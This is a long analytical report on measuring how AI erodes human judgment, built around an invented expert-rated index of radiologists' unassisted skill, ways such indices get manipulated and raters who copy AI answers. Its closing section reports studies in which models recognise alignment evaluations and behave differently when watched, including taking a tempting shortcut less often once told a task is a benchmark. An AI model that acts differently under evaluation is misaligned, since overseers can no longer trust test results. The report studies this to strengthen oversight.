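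AI output and human belief can reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of people hold a view, an AI trained on their writing repeats it, and each year the AI persuades a tenth of those who still disagree. After ten years 86% hold the view, although nobody has found new evidence. The next model then learns from a public that looks far more certain. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) formalise this kind of loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and simulate it with language models. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. These drops fit their hypothesis, but they could also occur because a new version attracts different users or tasks.

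In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model the incentive to learn. When people work something out for themselves, they improve their own decision and add a little to what everyone knows. Good personal advice from an AI makes that effort less worthwhile, so less general knowledge accumulates. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely.

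These models show that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, not that one is under way. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort when advice improves, which researchers could measure. A more general objection to gradual scenarios is that a slow decline gives people years to notice and respond, as teachers did when they moved exams back under supervision. But people might lose the judgment they need to notice the decline, and in RAND's end state, where they can no longer take decisions back from AI, noticing might not be enough.

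### Testing whether a loss can be reversed

An organisation can find out how well it would recover before a collapse happens. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend estimating recovery directly where possible, because rising variance can have other causes. One way is to disturb a system slightly and time how long it takes to return to normal. In a radiology department, the disturbance would be a longer run of test days without AI.

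The department could switch the software off for four weeks each year and measure how long its radiologists take to regain a fixed standard, such as their accuracy when the software arrived. If they needed three days in the first year, ten in the third and more than four weeks in the fifth, the department would be losing its ability to recover. A fixed standard matters because comparing each year only with the year before could miss a steady decline.

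A single department would struggle to measure recovery time accurately. If it reads 100 scans a day and gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves its daily accuracy by four percentage points, so it could not tell a three-day recovery from a five-day one. Pooling results from 20 departments that together read 2,000 scans a day would reduce that variation to about one point.

A four-week test can show whether people are able to recover a skill they once had, but not whether newcomers can acquire it. To find that out, the department would need to train a small group without software every few years and compare them with earlier groups at the same stage. If nobody was left who could train them, the department would already know that newcomers could no longer learn the skill there.

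### Which signs might move early?

A useful leading indicator for AI should change while assisted work still looks fine. These are candidates rather than established measures:

| Candidate | Why it might move early | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to restore normal work without AI | Backup capacity can shrink for years before an outage reveals it | The AI may have taken on new tasks that people never did |
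| Share of training cases that newcomers do unaided | Today's trainees are the teachers of ten years from now | Fewer but better-chosen cases may teach as much |
| Number and age of people who can teach the skill | Retirements are predictable long in advance | Some younger people may have the skill without anyone having tested them |
| Share of AI output that someone checks against an independent source | People may stop checking long before a serious error gets through | More reliable AI needs fewer checks |
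| Variety of opinions that people record before seeing AI advice | Opinions may converge before anyone can tell that they are wrong | People may be converging on the truth |
| Money spent on second readers and other backups | Managers decide to drop a backup before anyone loses the skill | The backup may have been wasteful |

Several of these resemble the order that Sato and colleagues found in democracies, where oversight tends to weaken before elections do. If judgment declined similarly, we would lose the people and procedures that check AI before the quality of the finished work fell. This is only an analogy, and the order in democracies is disputed, which is a reason not to rely on it.

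There are no past cases on which to train any of the candidate indicators. V-Dem's forecasters had more than 7,000 yearly observations, about 280 of which came shortly before a transition. An index of ten professions in twenty countries would cover 200 profession-country pairs. If 2% of them began a serious decline each year, researchers would see four declines a year and need 25 years to collect 100, assuming they could agree on what counted as one. Older technologies such as autopilots might provide some partial cases, but they don't advise people on matters such as how to vote.

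Until there are cases to study, the safest indicators are those whose link to the outcome doesn't depend on statistics. If 12 of a department's 20 skilled readers are over 55 and everyone retires by 65, no more than eight will be left in ten years. The department can also count the replacements it is training today.

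## Would an expert-coded index measure loss of independent judgment?

Nobody appears to run an expert-rated index of independent judgment. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making. The closest running project, *Tracking AI Influence*, follows AI's role in society rather than how well people judge. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026), a framework for dividing mental work between people and AI, uses epistemic agency as its central standard but leaves open how to measure it in a particular field. The index here is therefore an invented example, kept narrow to make clear which results would count against it.

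### A question about radiologists

Each score would describe one profession in one country in one year, such as Norwegian radiologists in 2026. A score for a whole country would mix radiologists with judges and journalists, and a single hospital has too few outsiders who know it well. Experts would answer this question:

> *How many of this country's qualified radiologists could reach and defend diagnoses on an ordinary mix of scans if their AI software were unavailable for a month?* Defending a diagnosis means showing a colleague which features of the scan support it and what finding would change it.

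| Answer | Share who could | A typical month without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 10% | Hospitals postpone almost every scan or send it abroad |
| 1 | 10–40% | A few senior radiologists read the urgent scans and the rest wait |
| 2 | 40–60% | Most departments keep working, but colleagues redo many reports |
| 3 | 60–90% | Departments slow down and ask for help with difficult scans |
| 4 | Over 90% | Departments slow down but can justify nearly every report |

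V-Dem's question on political killings requires experts to weigh the number of killings against the leaders' role in them. For the radiologist question, experts estimate only a share, and the percentages leave less room for them to interpret "most" differently. The radiologists have a month to get back into practice, so being rusty doesn't count as losing the skill.

The experts would need to have watched many radiologists work without software. Candidates include examiners for the specialist qualification, heads of training programmes, and researchers who test how accurately radiologists read scans. Anyone who has invested in a company that sells the software should not take part, as V-Dem turns away people close to political parties.

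Even these experts might not know the answer. Political killings leave witnesses and sometimes court records, but when people in a profession always work with software, there is little evidence of what they could do without it. Examiners see young candidates, not their fifty-year-old colleagues. Other experts would have to guess from finished reports, which the software has improved.

*Strategies of Validation* (McMann, Pemstein and colleagues, 2016) advises researchers to examine how a dataset was produced, since there is no "dataset of truth" to compare it with. Researchers can't prove that an expert rated civil society in Argentina in 1950 correctly, but they can check whether V-Dem recruited experts and combined their ratings without bias. Such checks are less helpful for an index of independent judgment, because even unbiased recruitment can't supply information that nobody has. The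 questionnaire should therefore ask experts what they based each rating on, such as an outage, an exam or a general impression.

McMann and colleagues also found that, on a few of V-Dem's corruption indicators, female experts rated countries as more corrupt on average than male experts did. If examiners and researchers gave systematically different answers about the same radiologists, the organisers would similarly need to find out why.

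### Results that would count for or against it

Adcock and Collier (2002), in *Measurement Validity*, separate disputes about what a concept means from the question of whether a measure captures it. Researchers settle on one definition, then test the measure against that. McMann, Pemstein and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Data Quality*, recommend combining several kinds of check. For the radiology index, they could look like this:

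| Check | Data | Evidence for the index | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The question and the definition of epistemic agency | The question covers every part of the definition | It leaves out a part or adds something else |
| Agreement with related measures | Tests without AI on a random sample of radiologists | Ratings fall where test results fall | Ratings fall where test results don't |
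| Separation from other concepts | AI adoption rates | Ratings differ where adoption is equal but test results aren't | Ratings follow adoption whatever the tests show |
| Known cases | Groups whose order nobody disputes | Experts put them in that order | Experts rate them alike or in reverse |

The index would fail the content check if its organisers said it measured epistemic agency, because the question about radiologists leaves out two parts of it. One is their judgment about when to trust the software, the part whose loss damages epistemic agency most directly. The other is accurate self-assessment, which *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* treats as critical. The sociologist Pamela Paxton found a similar mistake in research on democracy, where several scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions but counted only whether men could vote. The organisers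 could add questions on both missing parts, or call the index a measure of unassisted diagnosis, which it might well be.

Comparing the expert ratings with AI-free tests would be the most informative check, but twenty countries would give only an imprecise estimate of how well they agree. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and the tests 0.8, their correlation could reach only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.8), even if both measured the same thing. If the organisers found a correlation of 0.6 across twenty countries, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the agreement could be weak or close to the maximum.

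A high correlation between the ratings and the test results across countries could also mislead. Rich countries may have both better-trained radiologists and experts who think well of them, in which case the two measures would agree even if the experts never noticed a decline. The organisers should therefore compare changes in the ratings with changes in the test results. They should also withhold the test results from the experts until all the ratings are in, since the experts might otherwise copy them.

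Separation from adoption rates is harder to judge, because heavy use of AI may really cause deskilling. Some correlation between the two is therefore no reason to reject the index. Four invented countries show what to look for:

| Country | Scans read with AI | Correct without AI | Rating if experts judge ability | Rating if experts judge adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
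| B | 90% | 65% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 20% | 85% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 20% | 65% | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Countries A and D are the useful ones for testing the index. If it rated A below D, it would be measuring how much radiologists use AI, which the organisers could learn more cheaply from sales figures.

The organisers could test the index on a known case by asking experts the same question about first-year trainees and qualified radiologists. An index that rated the two groups equally would be useless, though passing this test would show only that experts can see a very large difference. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies had different results on whether doctors' skills fall after AI arrives, so using a fall in ratings as the test would assume what the index is supposed to find out.

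Software outages would provide a harder test of the ratings. Experts could rate fifty hospital departments in advance, and whenever one lost its software for several weeks, the organisers could compare its performance during the outage with its rating.

### Which direction is decline?

Experts on AI and judgment may disagree even about whether a given change is a gain or a loss of independent judgment, whereas V-Dem can safely assume that no expert reads its scale of political killings in reverse.

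Suppose radiologists stop reading the easiest half of their scans and only supervise the software that reads them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* holds that epistemic agency requires people to help build an answer, not just passively supervise. An expert who agreed would rate the radiologists' independent judgment lower. But Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI could free people's attention for critical thinking and make them more aware of their own biases. An expert who expected that might rate the radiologists' judgment higher, because they now have more time for difficult scans.

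If experts were simply asked how good radiologists' judgment was, the result would depend on which experts answered. Suppose this change happens in two countries with five experts each. In the first, four experts lower their ratings by one level and one raises hers by one level, so the average falls by 0.6. In the second, the split is reversed and the average rises by 0.6. V-Dem's model would probably push the two scores further apart, because it would give less weight to the one expert in each country who disagreed with the other four.

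Letting the model decide which experts read the scale upside down would not solve the problem. In the model, an expert's answers depend on the country's true value z only through β × z, where β is the expert's reliability. If every β and every z changed sign, each product would stay the same:

(−β) × (−z) = β × z

With the same thresholds, the ratings would therefore fit declining judgment exactly as well as improving judgment. V-Dem avoids this by restricting β to positive values, but this fixes the direction before anyone looks at the ratings.

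The organisers could measure how serious the disagreement is by asking experts to rank two anchoring vignettes, one about a team that reads every scan and one about a team that supervises. V-Dem replaces vignettes that experts rank in different orders, but replacing them here would hide the disagreement. If a third of the experts ranked the two teams in the opposite order from the rest, no single scale could represent everyone's answers.

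Asking experts about facts avoids much of this problem. Two experts can agree that 40% of radiologists could manage without AI even if one thinks that is a disaster and the other thinks it matters no more than the decline of long division by hand. The index would then measure ability, and readers would have to decide whether a fall was a loss. So the narrow question about radiologists is probably more useful than a broad one about epistemic agency.

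### Skills that go out of date

Even a factual question needs a list of the skills that matter, and that list will change. In this invented example, radiologists get worse at an old skill and better at a new one:

| Share of radiologists who can | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Find small nodules without AI | 80% | 65% |
| Explain a diagnosis to a colleague | 80% | 78% |
| Recognise scans on which the software tends to fail | 40% | 75% |
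| Average of the first two | 80% | 72% |
| Average of all three | 67% | 73% |

An index would show a decline if it included only the first two skills and an improvement if it also included the third, with no mistake in either version.

Democracy researchers have the same problem when they rate the nineteenth century, when countries considered pioneers of democracy did not let women vote. Some researchers therefore judge each period by its own standards. A similar index for radiologists would measure whether they could do what their job required at the time.

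Updating the list of skills as jobs change could hide the loss that people fear. If the job shrank to approving the software's reports, radiologists could meet its standards without being able to read a scan. Keeping the 2026 list forever would not work either, because it would eventually test skills that nobody needs. Whenever the list changed, the organisers could have experts give ratings using both the old and new lists for several years, and publish both versions of the index. Readers could then see how much of a change in the score came from the new list.

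### A missing starting point

An index that began in 2026 would start after many hospitals had already adopted AI. If 88% of radiologists could work without AI in 2016, 80% in 2026 and 70% in 2036, the index would show a fall of 10 percentage points instead of 18.

V-Dem fills such gaps by asking experts about the past. Its historical data go back to 1789 for 91 countries, but Pemstein and colleagues note that most ratings for years before 1900 come from a single expert per country and are much less certain. Experts on radiology could rate 2015 from memory, but they would know what has happened since. To see how memory changes, the organisers could ask the same experts to rate 2026 twice, in 2026 and again in 2031. If their later ratings were higher, their ratings of 2015 would probably be too high as well.

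Repeating old studies may provide firmer evidence. Researchers who tested radiologists without AI in 2012 may still have the scans and know which patients turned out to have cancer. Today's radiologists could read the same scans, again without AI. A lower score than in 2012 would not prove that radiologists had lost skill, because the earlier volunteers may have been unusually good and today's radiologists may be used to sharper images.

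For most kinds of judgment, researchers will have to record a new baseline and wait. *新研究：过度依赖AI削弱批判性思维 识假能力降15%* (2026), an item from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, describes a small example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. AI assistants raised their accuracy by 21% on average, but in the fourth week, their accuracy without AI on new images was 15.3% lower than at the start. Harder images or boredom could also cause such a drop, so a baseline is much more useful with a comparison group that doesn't use AI.

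### Worse alone, better together

A profession can know more even if each of its members can do less alone. Suppose five radiologists discuss each difficult scan and go with the majority. Before AI, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Later, each follows software that is right 90% of the time, but can manage only 70% without it:

| Share of correct diagnoses | Before AI | All five use one product | Each uses a different product |
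|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist without AI | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| One radiologist in daily work | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of the five | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Average of the three rows | 85% | 83% | 86% |

When the five radiologists share one product, they always make the same mistakes, so their meeting adds nothing and the group does worse than before. When they use five products with independent errors, the group does better than before, although its members have lost just as much skill. Real products would share some errors, so the true result would lie between these two. The average in the last row barely changes in either case, although the figures above it change by up to 10 points.

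Experts asked for one overall rating would have to do this averaging in their heads. One expert might rate mainly the individual radiologists and another the group, and their disagreement would look like a difference in strictness or reliability. The question about a month without AI avoids this problem by covering only the individuals, so it would need a companion question about how well groups of radiologists catch one another's mistakes.

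### Ratings, tests and logs

The main alternatives to expert ratings are direct tests and records of how people use AI. The comparison of hours assumes twenty countries, each with either five experts who spend three hours a year on the ratings or 400 randomly chosen radiologists who spend four hours a year on the test.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 300 hours a year | Any country or period that experts know, including judgments with no answer key | Hearsay, shared moods and differing standards |
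| Tests without AI | 32,000 hours a year | Tasks with known answers, from the first test onward | Radiologists who refuse to take part, and extra effort during tests |
| Usage logs | Little per case, once a company grants access | Everyone who uses one company's product | Errors in classifying the records, and changes in who uses the product |

Tests cost about a hundred times as much as ratings but can detect much smaller changes. Answer 3 in the index covers any share from 60% to 90%, so if the share of radiologists who could work without AI fell from 88% to 62%, an expert who knew both figures exactly would still give the same answer. A test of 400 radiologists a year would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to about 72%. Asking experts for a percentage instead of a level would remove the wide categories, but few experts could estimate it precisely enough to show a fall that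 small.

Usage logs record what people do while the AI is on. A log from scanning software could show that radiologists accept its marks more often and spend less time on each scan, but not what they would have concluded alone. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied have the same limitation. Logs are more useful for deciding where to test. If radiologists at one hospital suddenly started approving reports in half the time, researchers could test those radiologists first.

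An expert-coded index of radiologists would therefore mostly measure what well-placed observers believe about how radiologists perform without AI. Where researchers can test radiologists directly, they should trust the tests more than the ratings. Expert ratings would add most in countries and years without tests, and for political or moral judgments that have no answer key.

### What would combining them add?

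A latent-variable model could use ratings and tests together. It would treat a country's test result, T, as another sign of the same true value z that the experts perceive:

T = a + b × z + error

Here a and b convert the latent scale into test scores. The organisers could test only five of the twenty countries. This would take 8,000 hours instead of 32,000, and the results could help correct the ratings in the other fifteen.

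If ratings in the five tested countries fall by 0.3 on the latent scale over ten years while their test results stay the same, the model can attribute the fall to stricter experts. If ratings in an untested country fall by 0.5 over the same period, the model would attribute 0.3 of that to stricter standards and 0.2 to a real decline. This correction assumes that experts everywhere became stricter by the same amount, which the organisers could check by testing a few different countries each year. Pemstein and colleagues report that Marquardt has already combined V-Dem's ratings with comparable outside data, and they think the approach deserves more work.

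A model can correct a bias in this way only if some of its data don't have that bias. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent-variable model built from survey answers by 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking in their coursework. But the students reported both their AI use and their thinking habits, so those who judge themselves harshly may have given less favorable answers about both.

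### One index or several scores?

A combined model also assumes that its indicators measure the same thing. When V-Dem merges indicators into an index by factor analysis, it predicts each one as

c + d × ξ + random error

where ξ is the underlying quantity, and c and d are constants for that indicator. Pemstein and colleagues allow only positive values of d, so every indicator has to rise with ξ. But if the accuracy of daily work rises whenever unassisted skill falls, they can't both do so. The analysis would set d close to zero for one of them, and the index would follow the other. With three indicators of daily work and one of unassisted skill, the index would probably rise as the skill disappeared, and the loss would show up only as random error.

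Measures of democracy have moved apart in this way. Baron and colleagues show that V-Dem's score for Brazil and Little and Meng's index of objective facts moved roughly together from 2005 to 2016. Then V-Dem's score fell sharply while Little and Meng's rose. By 2020, Brazil had its worst V-Dem score since 2000 and its best score on Little and Meng's index. An average of the two would have hidden this disagreement, which was the best reason to look more closely at Brazil.

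The organisers should therefore combine only indicators that rise and fall together, such as finding nodules without AI and explaining what they mean. They should report unassisted skill, judgment about when to trust the software, and group accuracy separately. A hospital could not decide what to do from a single index, even though one would be easier to put in a headline. If unassisted skill is falling, radiologists need more practice without the software. If individual reports are improving while group decisions get worse, more practice may help less than buying a second product that makes different mistakes.

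## How could such an index be manipulated or corrupted?

An AI company and a campaign group could each get the result they wanted from the same data, without falsifying any of it, by choosing which skills the index covers. In the invented example of radiologists' changing skills, the index fell when it covered two skills and rose when it also covered a third, so the company would favour the longer list and the campaigners the shorter one. People can also influence an index by putting pressure on its experts, altering the ratings or the data behind them, or changing their own behaviour to suit the score. Governments and officials have tried most of these methods with international rankings of countries.

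### Choosing what to measure

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a firm. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, suggested that someone had manipulated the index to embarrass Chile's socialist president, Michelle Bachelet. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, concluded that Romer had no direct evidence of this. But Chile's ranking had fallen under Bachelet and risen under a right-leaning president, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the effect of the Bank's repeated changes of method.

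Changes of method also helped India. In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had risen from 130th to 100th, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi called a historic jump. When the think tank left out the newly added indicators, one of its researchers told The Quint, India rose only from about 119th to 114th. The World Bank replied that India had carried out eight reforms in a year and owed its performance directly to them. The reforms may well have been real, but the published ranks didn't show that most of the rise disappeared without the new indicators.

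A government that dislikes an index can also commission another. In early 2023 India's government asked the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank that works closely with it, to develop a democracy index, according to openDemocracy's *Inside India’s battle to control the democracy narrative*. Dawn's *India plans its own democracy index, after global rankings downgrade* (2024) adds that officials feared existing indices could hurt the country's credit rating. A separate Indian project, the Responsible Nations Index, ranked India 16th of 154 countries in 2026, ahead of the United States, France and Germany, according to ThePrint.

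A rival index isn't necessarily dishonest, since nobody has the sole right to define democracy or responsibility. Epistemic agency is even more open to competing definitions, because it has no established one. An AI company could publish an "empowerment index" that counts the tasks people complete with its assistant, and the index would probably rise every year.

### Putting pressure on the experts

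*Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022), a paper for the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, sets out the government's complaints about these indices. India's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index had fallen from 0.567 in 2013 to 0.357 in 2021. Sanyal and Arora object that such scores depend on a few experts' opinions and that the organisations reveal little about how they choose those experts, though they grant that V-Dem explains more than the others. They are concerned because the scores feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which they estimate make up 18–20% of a country's credit rating.

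Some of their criticisms are reasonable. They point out that experts in different countries can understand a question such as "How pervasive is corruption?" very differently, a problem that V-Dem's thresholds and bridge coders are meant to reduce. Others are weaker, such as the complaint that India scores zero on the use of referendums, which play no part in the formula for the Liberal Democracy Index.

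Officials also tried to influence a rating directly. According to openDemocracy, a committee of senior civil servants began tracking India's place in 32 global indices in 2020, and diplomats in London later offered data to the Economist Intelligence Unit, which publishes a democracy index. The unit's analyst declined and said that the unit never consults governments about its ratings.

V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, told openDemocracy that two well-known Indian professors had left V-Dem's advisory board because supporters of the ruling party harassed them, and that one had more or less lost his university post. V-Dem keeps its raters anonymous, but these advisers' names were public.

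Pressure of this kind could make a country look better. Suppose three experts rate a country 1 and two rate it 3, for an average of 1.8. If two of the experts who gave it a 1 resign out of fear, the average rises to 2.3, although the country has just become less free. V-Dem's model could correct part of this distortion if those experts were merely strict, but not if they knew about abuses the others had missed.

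Experts on AI and judgment would face milder pressure. A researcher who studies how radiologists use scanning software often needs the manufacturer's cooperation, and may want a job there later. The manufacturer could pressure her without making threats, by sharing its data with someone else next time.

### How China stayed in 78th place

The best-documented case of officials altering an index's data also comes from Doing Business. In 2017 the World Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member countries, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that China's ranking of 78th didn't reflect its reforms. The next edition was ready to print with China in 85th place. The Bank later hired a law firm to investigate what happened next. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm reviewed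 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

They found that aides to the Bank's president first had the team calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data added, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average of the two, but the same rule would also have raised other countries. Finally, a few of the team's leaders looked for individual answers that someone could reasonably question and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, and China came 78th again. Georgieva told Devex that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role.

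One of the three answers concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the team could defend changing the answer, and no other score moved because no other country had such a law. An index of judgment would contain many answers like this one. If three experts gave Norwegian radiologists a 2 and two gave them a 3, the average would be 2.4. An organiser who found fault with two of the lower ratings and dropped them would raise the average to 2.7, and could point to real experts who agreed with the higher score.

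In the 2020 edition, according to Machen and colleagues, a Bank director refused to count three reforms in Azerbaijan that the team had confirmed. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He said he distrusted the Azeri government and that the new method was more accurate. The team also raised Saudi Arabia's score so that the country overtook Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time, some of it on subjects the index measured.

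Staff feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts could have lost the right to stay in the United States, so they carried out changes they knew were wrong. They also had no written rule to cite against several of the changes, which broke only custom, so the director could argue that each was a matter of judgment.

The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business the day after the lawyers submitted their report. The lawyers had recommended measures including written procedures, regular outside audits, and keeping the rankings within the team until each Doing Business report was final. They also suggested that senior management approve changes of method, so that no director could make them alone. That approval would have given little protection in 2017, when the pressure came from senior management. They recommended separate rules to shield the team from the Bank's own leaders.

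The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), has adopted some safeguards of this kind. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) has a chapter on conflicts of interest and ethics. For *B-READY 2025*, reviewers reran the calculations and published a hash of every data file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one number produces a different code. Some of the data remain restricted, but anyone who gains access can use the hashes to check that the files are unchanged.

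A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. The team altered China's answers before publication, so a hash made on publication day would have matched the altered version. The people who run an index of judgment should therefore publish a hash of each expert's ratings on the day they arrive, before anyone calculates a score.

None of these safeguards affects which concept the index measures. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) reports that critics call B-READY "label washing" because they think it still puts the interests of private firms first.

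### Who holds the data?

In the Azerbaijan case, the director suspected the government of influencing the local businesspeople who supplied the Bank's data, but the team's check confirmed most of what the businesspeople had reported. An index of judgment would depend even more on suppliers with a stake in the score, because hospitals would provide the test results and AI companies would provide the usage records, such as the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

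A company could influence the result without falsifying any records, by choosing which ones to share. Suppose that 8% of conversations about relationships are potentially disempowering, compared with 1% of all others. If conversations about relationships make up 20% of a sample taken at weekends, the overall rate is 2.4%. If they make up 10% of a sample taken on working days, it is 1.7%. A company that switched from weekend to working-day samples could report that the problem had shrunk by more than a quarter.

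Companies have a reason to prefer the lower estimate of erosion, since they earn money when people use their products and a falling score might lead to regulation. Campaign groups have the opposite incentive, because they depend on attention and donations, and a steep decline attracts more of both. They could also encourage their most worried members to volunteer as raters. Publishing only ratings that both enthusiasts and critics support, as X does with Community Notes, would limit the effect if volunteers were honest about which group they belonged to.

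### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking became a target for many governments. Verdict reports that leaders including David Cameron and Vladimir Putin set national goals based on it, and that the bank made some loans conditional on a better ranking.

India ranked 142nd when Modi took office in 2014 and 63rd in 2019. The Bank assessed only two Indian cities, Delhi and Mumbai, and openDemocracy describes how the government looked for small procedural changes that would raise the score there, such as dropping the rule that a new firm needed an official company seal and moving export documents online. These changes probably helped some firms a little. But before anyone was aiming at the ranking, a country that made it easier to register a firm had probably improved much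 else too. Once a government worked through the ranking's criteria one by one, the ranking became a weaker indicator of everything the criteria left out.

The same could happen to a test of radiologists. Suppose that they read five kinds of scan in equal numbers, that the index tests only one kind, and that every 10 hours of practice on one kind of scan raises accuracy on it by one percentage point:

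| How the hospital spends 100 hours of practice | Gain on the tested kind | Average gain on all five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours on each kind | 2 points | 2 points |
| 100 hours on the tested kind | 10 points | 2 points |

The second hospital would climb the ranking five times as fast, even though its radiologists would be no better overall. If extra practice on one kind of scan brought smaller and smaller gains, its radiologists would end up worse than those at the first hospital.

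AI companies could similarly adjust their assistants to improve their scores. If the index counted how often people record their own opinion before seeing the AI's advice, an assistant could ask for one every time, and users would learn to type a word or two to get past the question. If it counted how many of the AI's mistakes people catch, a company could let through more mistakes that are easy to spot. The detection rate would rise even though users still missed the subtle errors. Neither change would require bad intentions, because a product team that had to improve a number every three months might arrive at it by trial and error, much as leaders may have found ways to weaken democracy that election statistics miss.

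### Raters who ask an AI

An expert rating Norwegian radiologists, or anyone filling in a questionnaire at home, may ask an AI assistant for an answer. The index would then partly reflect the assistant's answers instead of people's independent judgment.

In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, AI advice made people more confident and much less willing to say "I don't know". An expert without direct knowledge of a country should leave the question blank or report low confidence. V-Dem gives more weight to confident ratings when it sets a country's starting value, so an expert whose confidence came from an AI assistant would gain influence over that value.

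The ratings would also depend on which assistant the expert asked. In the study by Weidmann and colleagues, GPT-4o rated countries 0.28 of a level lower on average than V-Dem's experts did, and Llama-3.1 rated them half a level higher. If three of a country's five experts copied GPT-4o one year and Llama-3.1 the next, the plain average would typically rise by almost half a level (0.6 × 0.78) with no change in the country. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1, but only because these two models differed from the experts in opposite directions. Weidmann and colleagues warn that researchers would have to measure each model's bias before relying on such a combination.

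In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the exercise in autumn 2026 with newer models, using 53 indicators for 171 countries. The commercial model JEV, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.68 with V-Dem's scores. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o both reached 0.63, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.59, and Llama-3.1 reached 0.50. A correlation doesn't reveal a constant bias, since a model that rated every country one level too high would still have a correlation of 1.

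Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the newer models may have reproduced some of the answers from their training data. V-Dem published the 2023 scores used in the test after developers had trained GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 but before they trained the other three models. GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-4o despite this advantage, so memorization may not have helped it much, though it is also a low-cost model.

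Every model also did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year, which matters more for measuring slow erosion. An assistant that has memorized last year's index may repeat it. If experts then copy the assistant, the new index will look like the old one, and the next assistant will learn from both. A real decline could go unrecorded for years.

### Why copied answers look reliable

If three of five experts copy the same assistant, they will agree perfectly. V-Dem's model estimates reliability from agreement, so it would probably assign very small errors to those three and large errors to the two who worked alone.

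Suppose that each expert's own errors have a typical size of 1, and that the assistant is exactly as accurate as an expert:

| Situation | How the ratings count | Typical error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| All five judge for themselves | Equally | 0.45 |
| Three copy one assistant | The three copies count as one | 0.58 |
| Three copy one assistant | All five count equally | 0.66 |
| Three copy one assistant | Only the copies count | 1.00 |

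A model that relied completely on agreement would produce the result in the last row, with more than twice the error of an honest panel. It would also produce a narrower uncertainty interval, because it would treat three identical answers as strong evidence. V-Dem's starting assumptions about reliability would probably keep the model from relying on agreement completely, but they would correct only part of the error. Three bribed experts who coordinated their answers would have the same effect.

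Publishing each expert's ratings would let outsiders see that the same three people always agree. But they might agree because they know the subject well, so the organisers would need a way to tell whether they were copying an assistant. They could include a few invented cases on which the popular assistants give an unusual answer. If an expert working alone would pick that answer one time in five, the chance of her matching the assistant on at least four of five cases is about 0.7%. Among 100 honest experts, fewer than one on average would be wrongly suspected. The organisers would have to write new cases whenever the assistants changed, and the test would miss experts who used a less common assistant.

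### Assistants that recognise a test

An index might also include tests of the assistants, such as whether they encourage users to think for themselves. These tests are weaker if an assistant can tell it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

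A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

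In a small forum test, a single sentence had a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.2's predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The test was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

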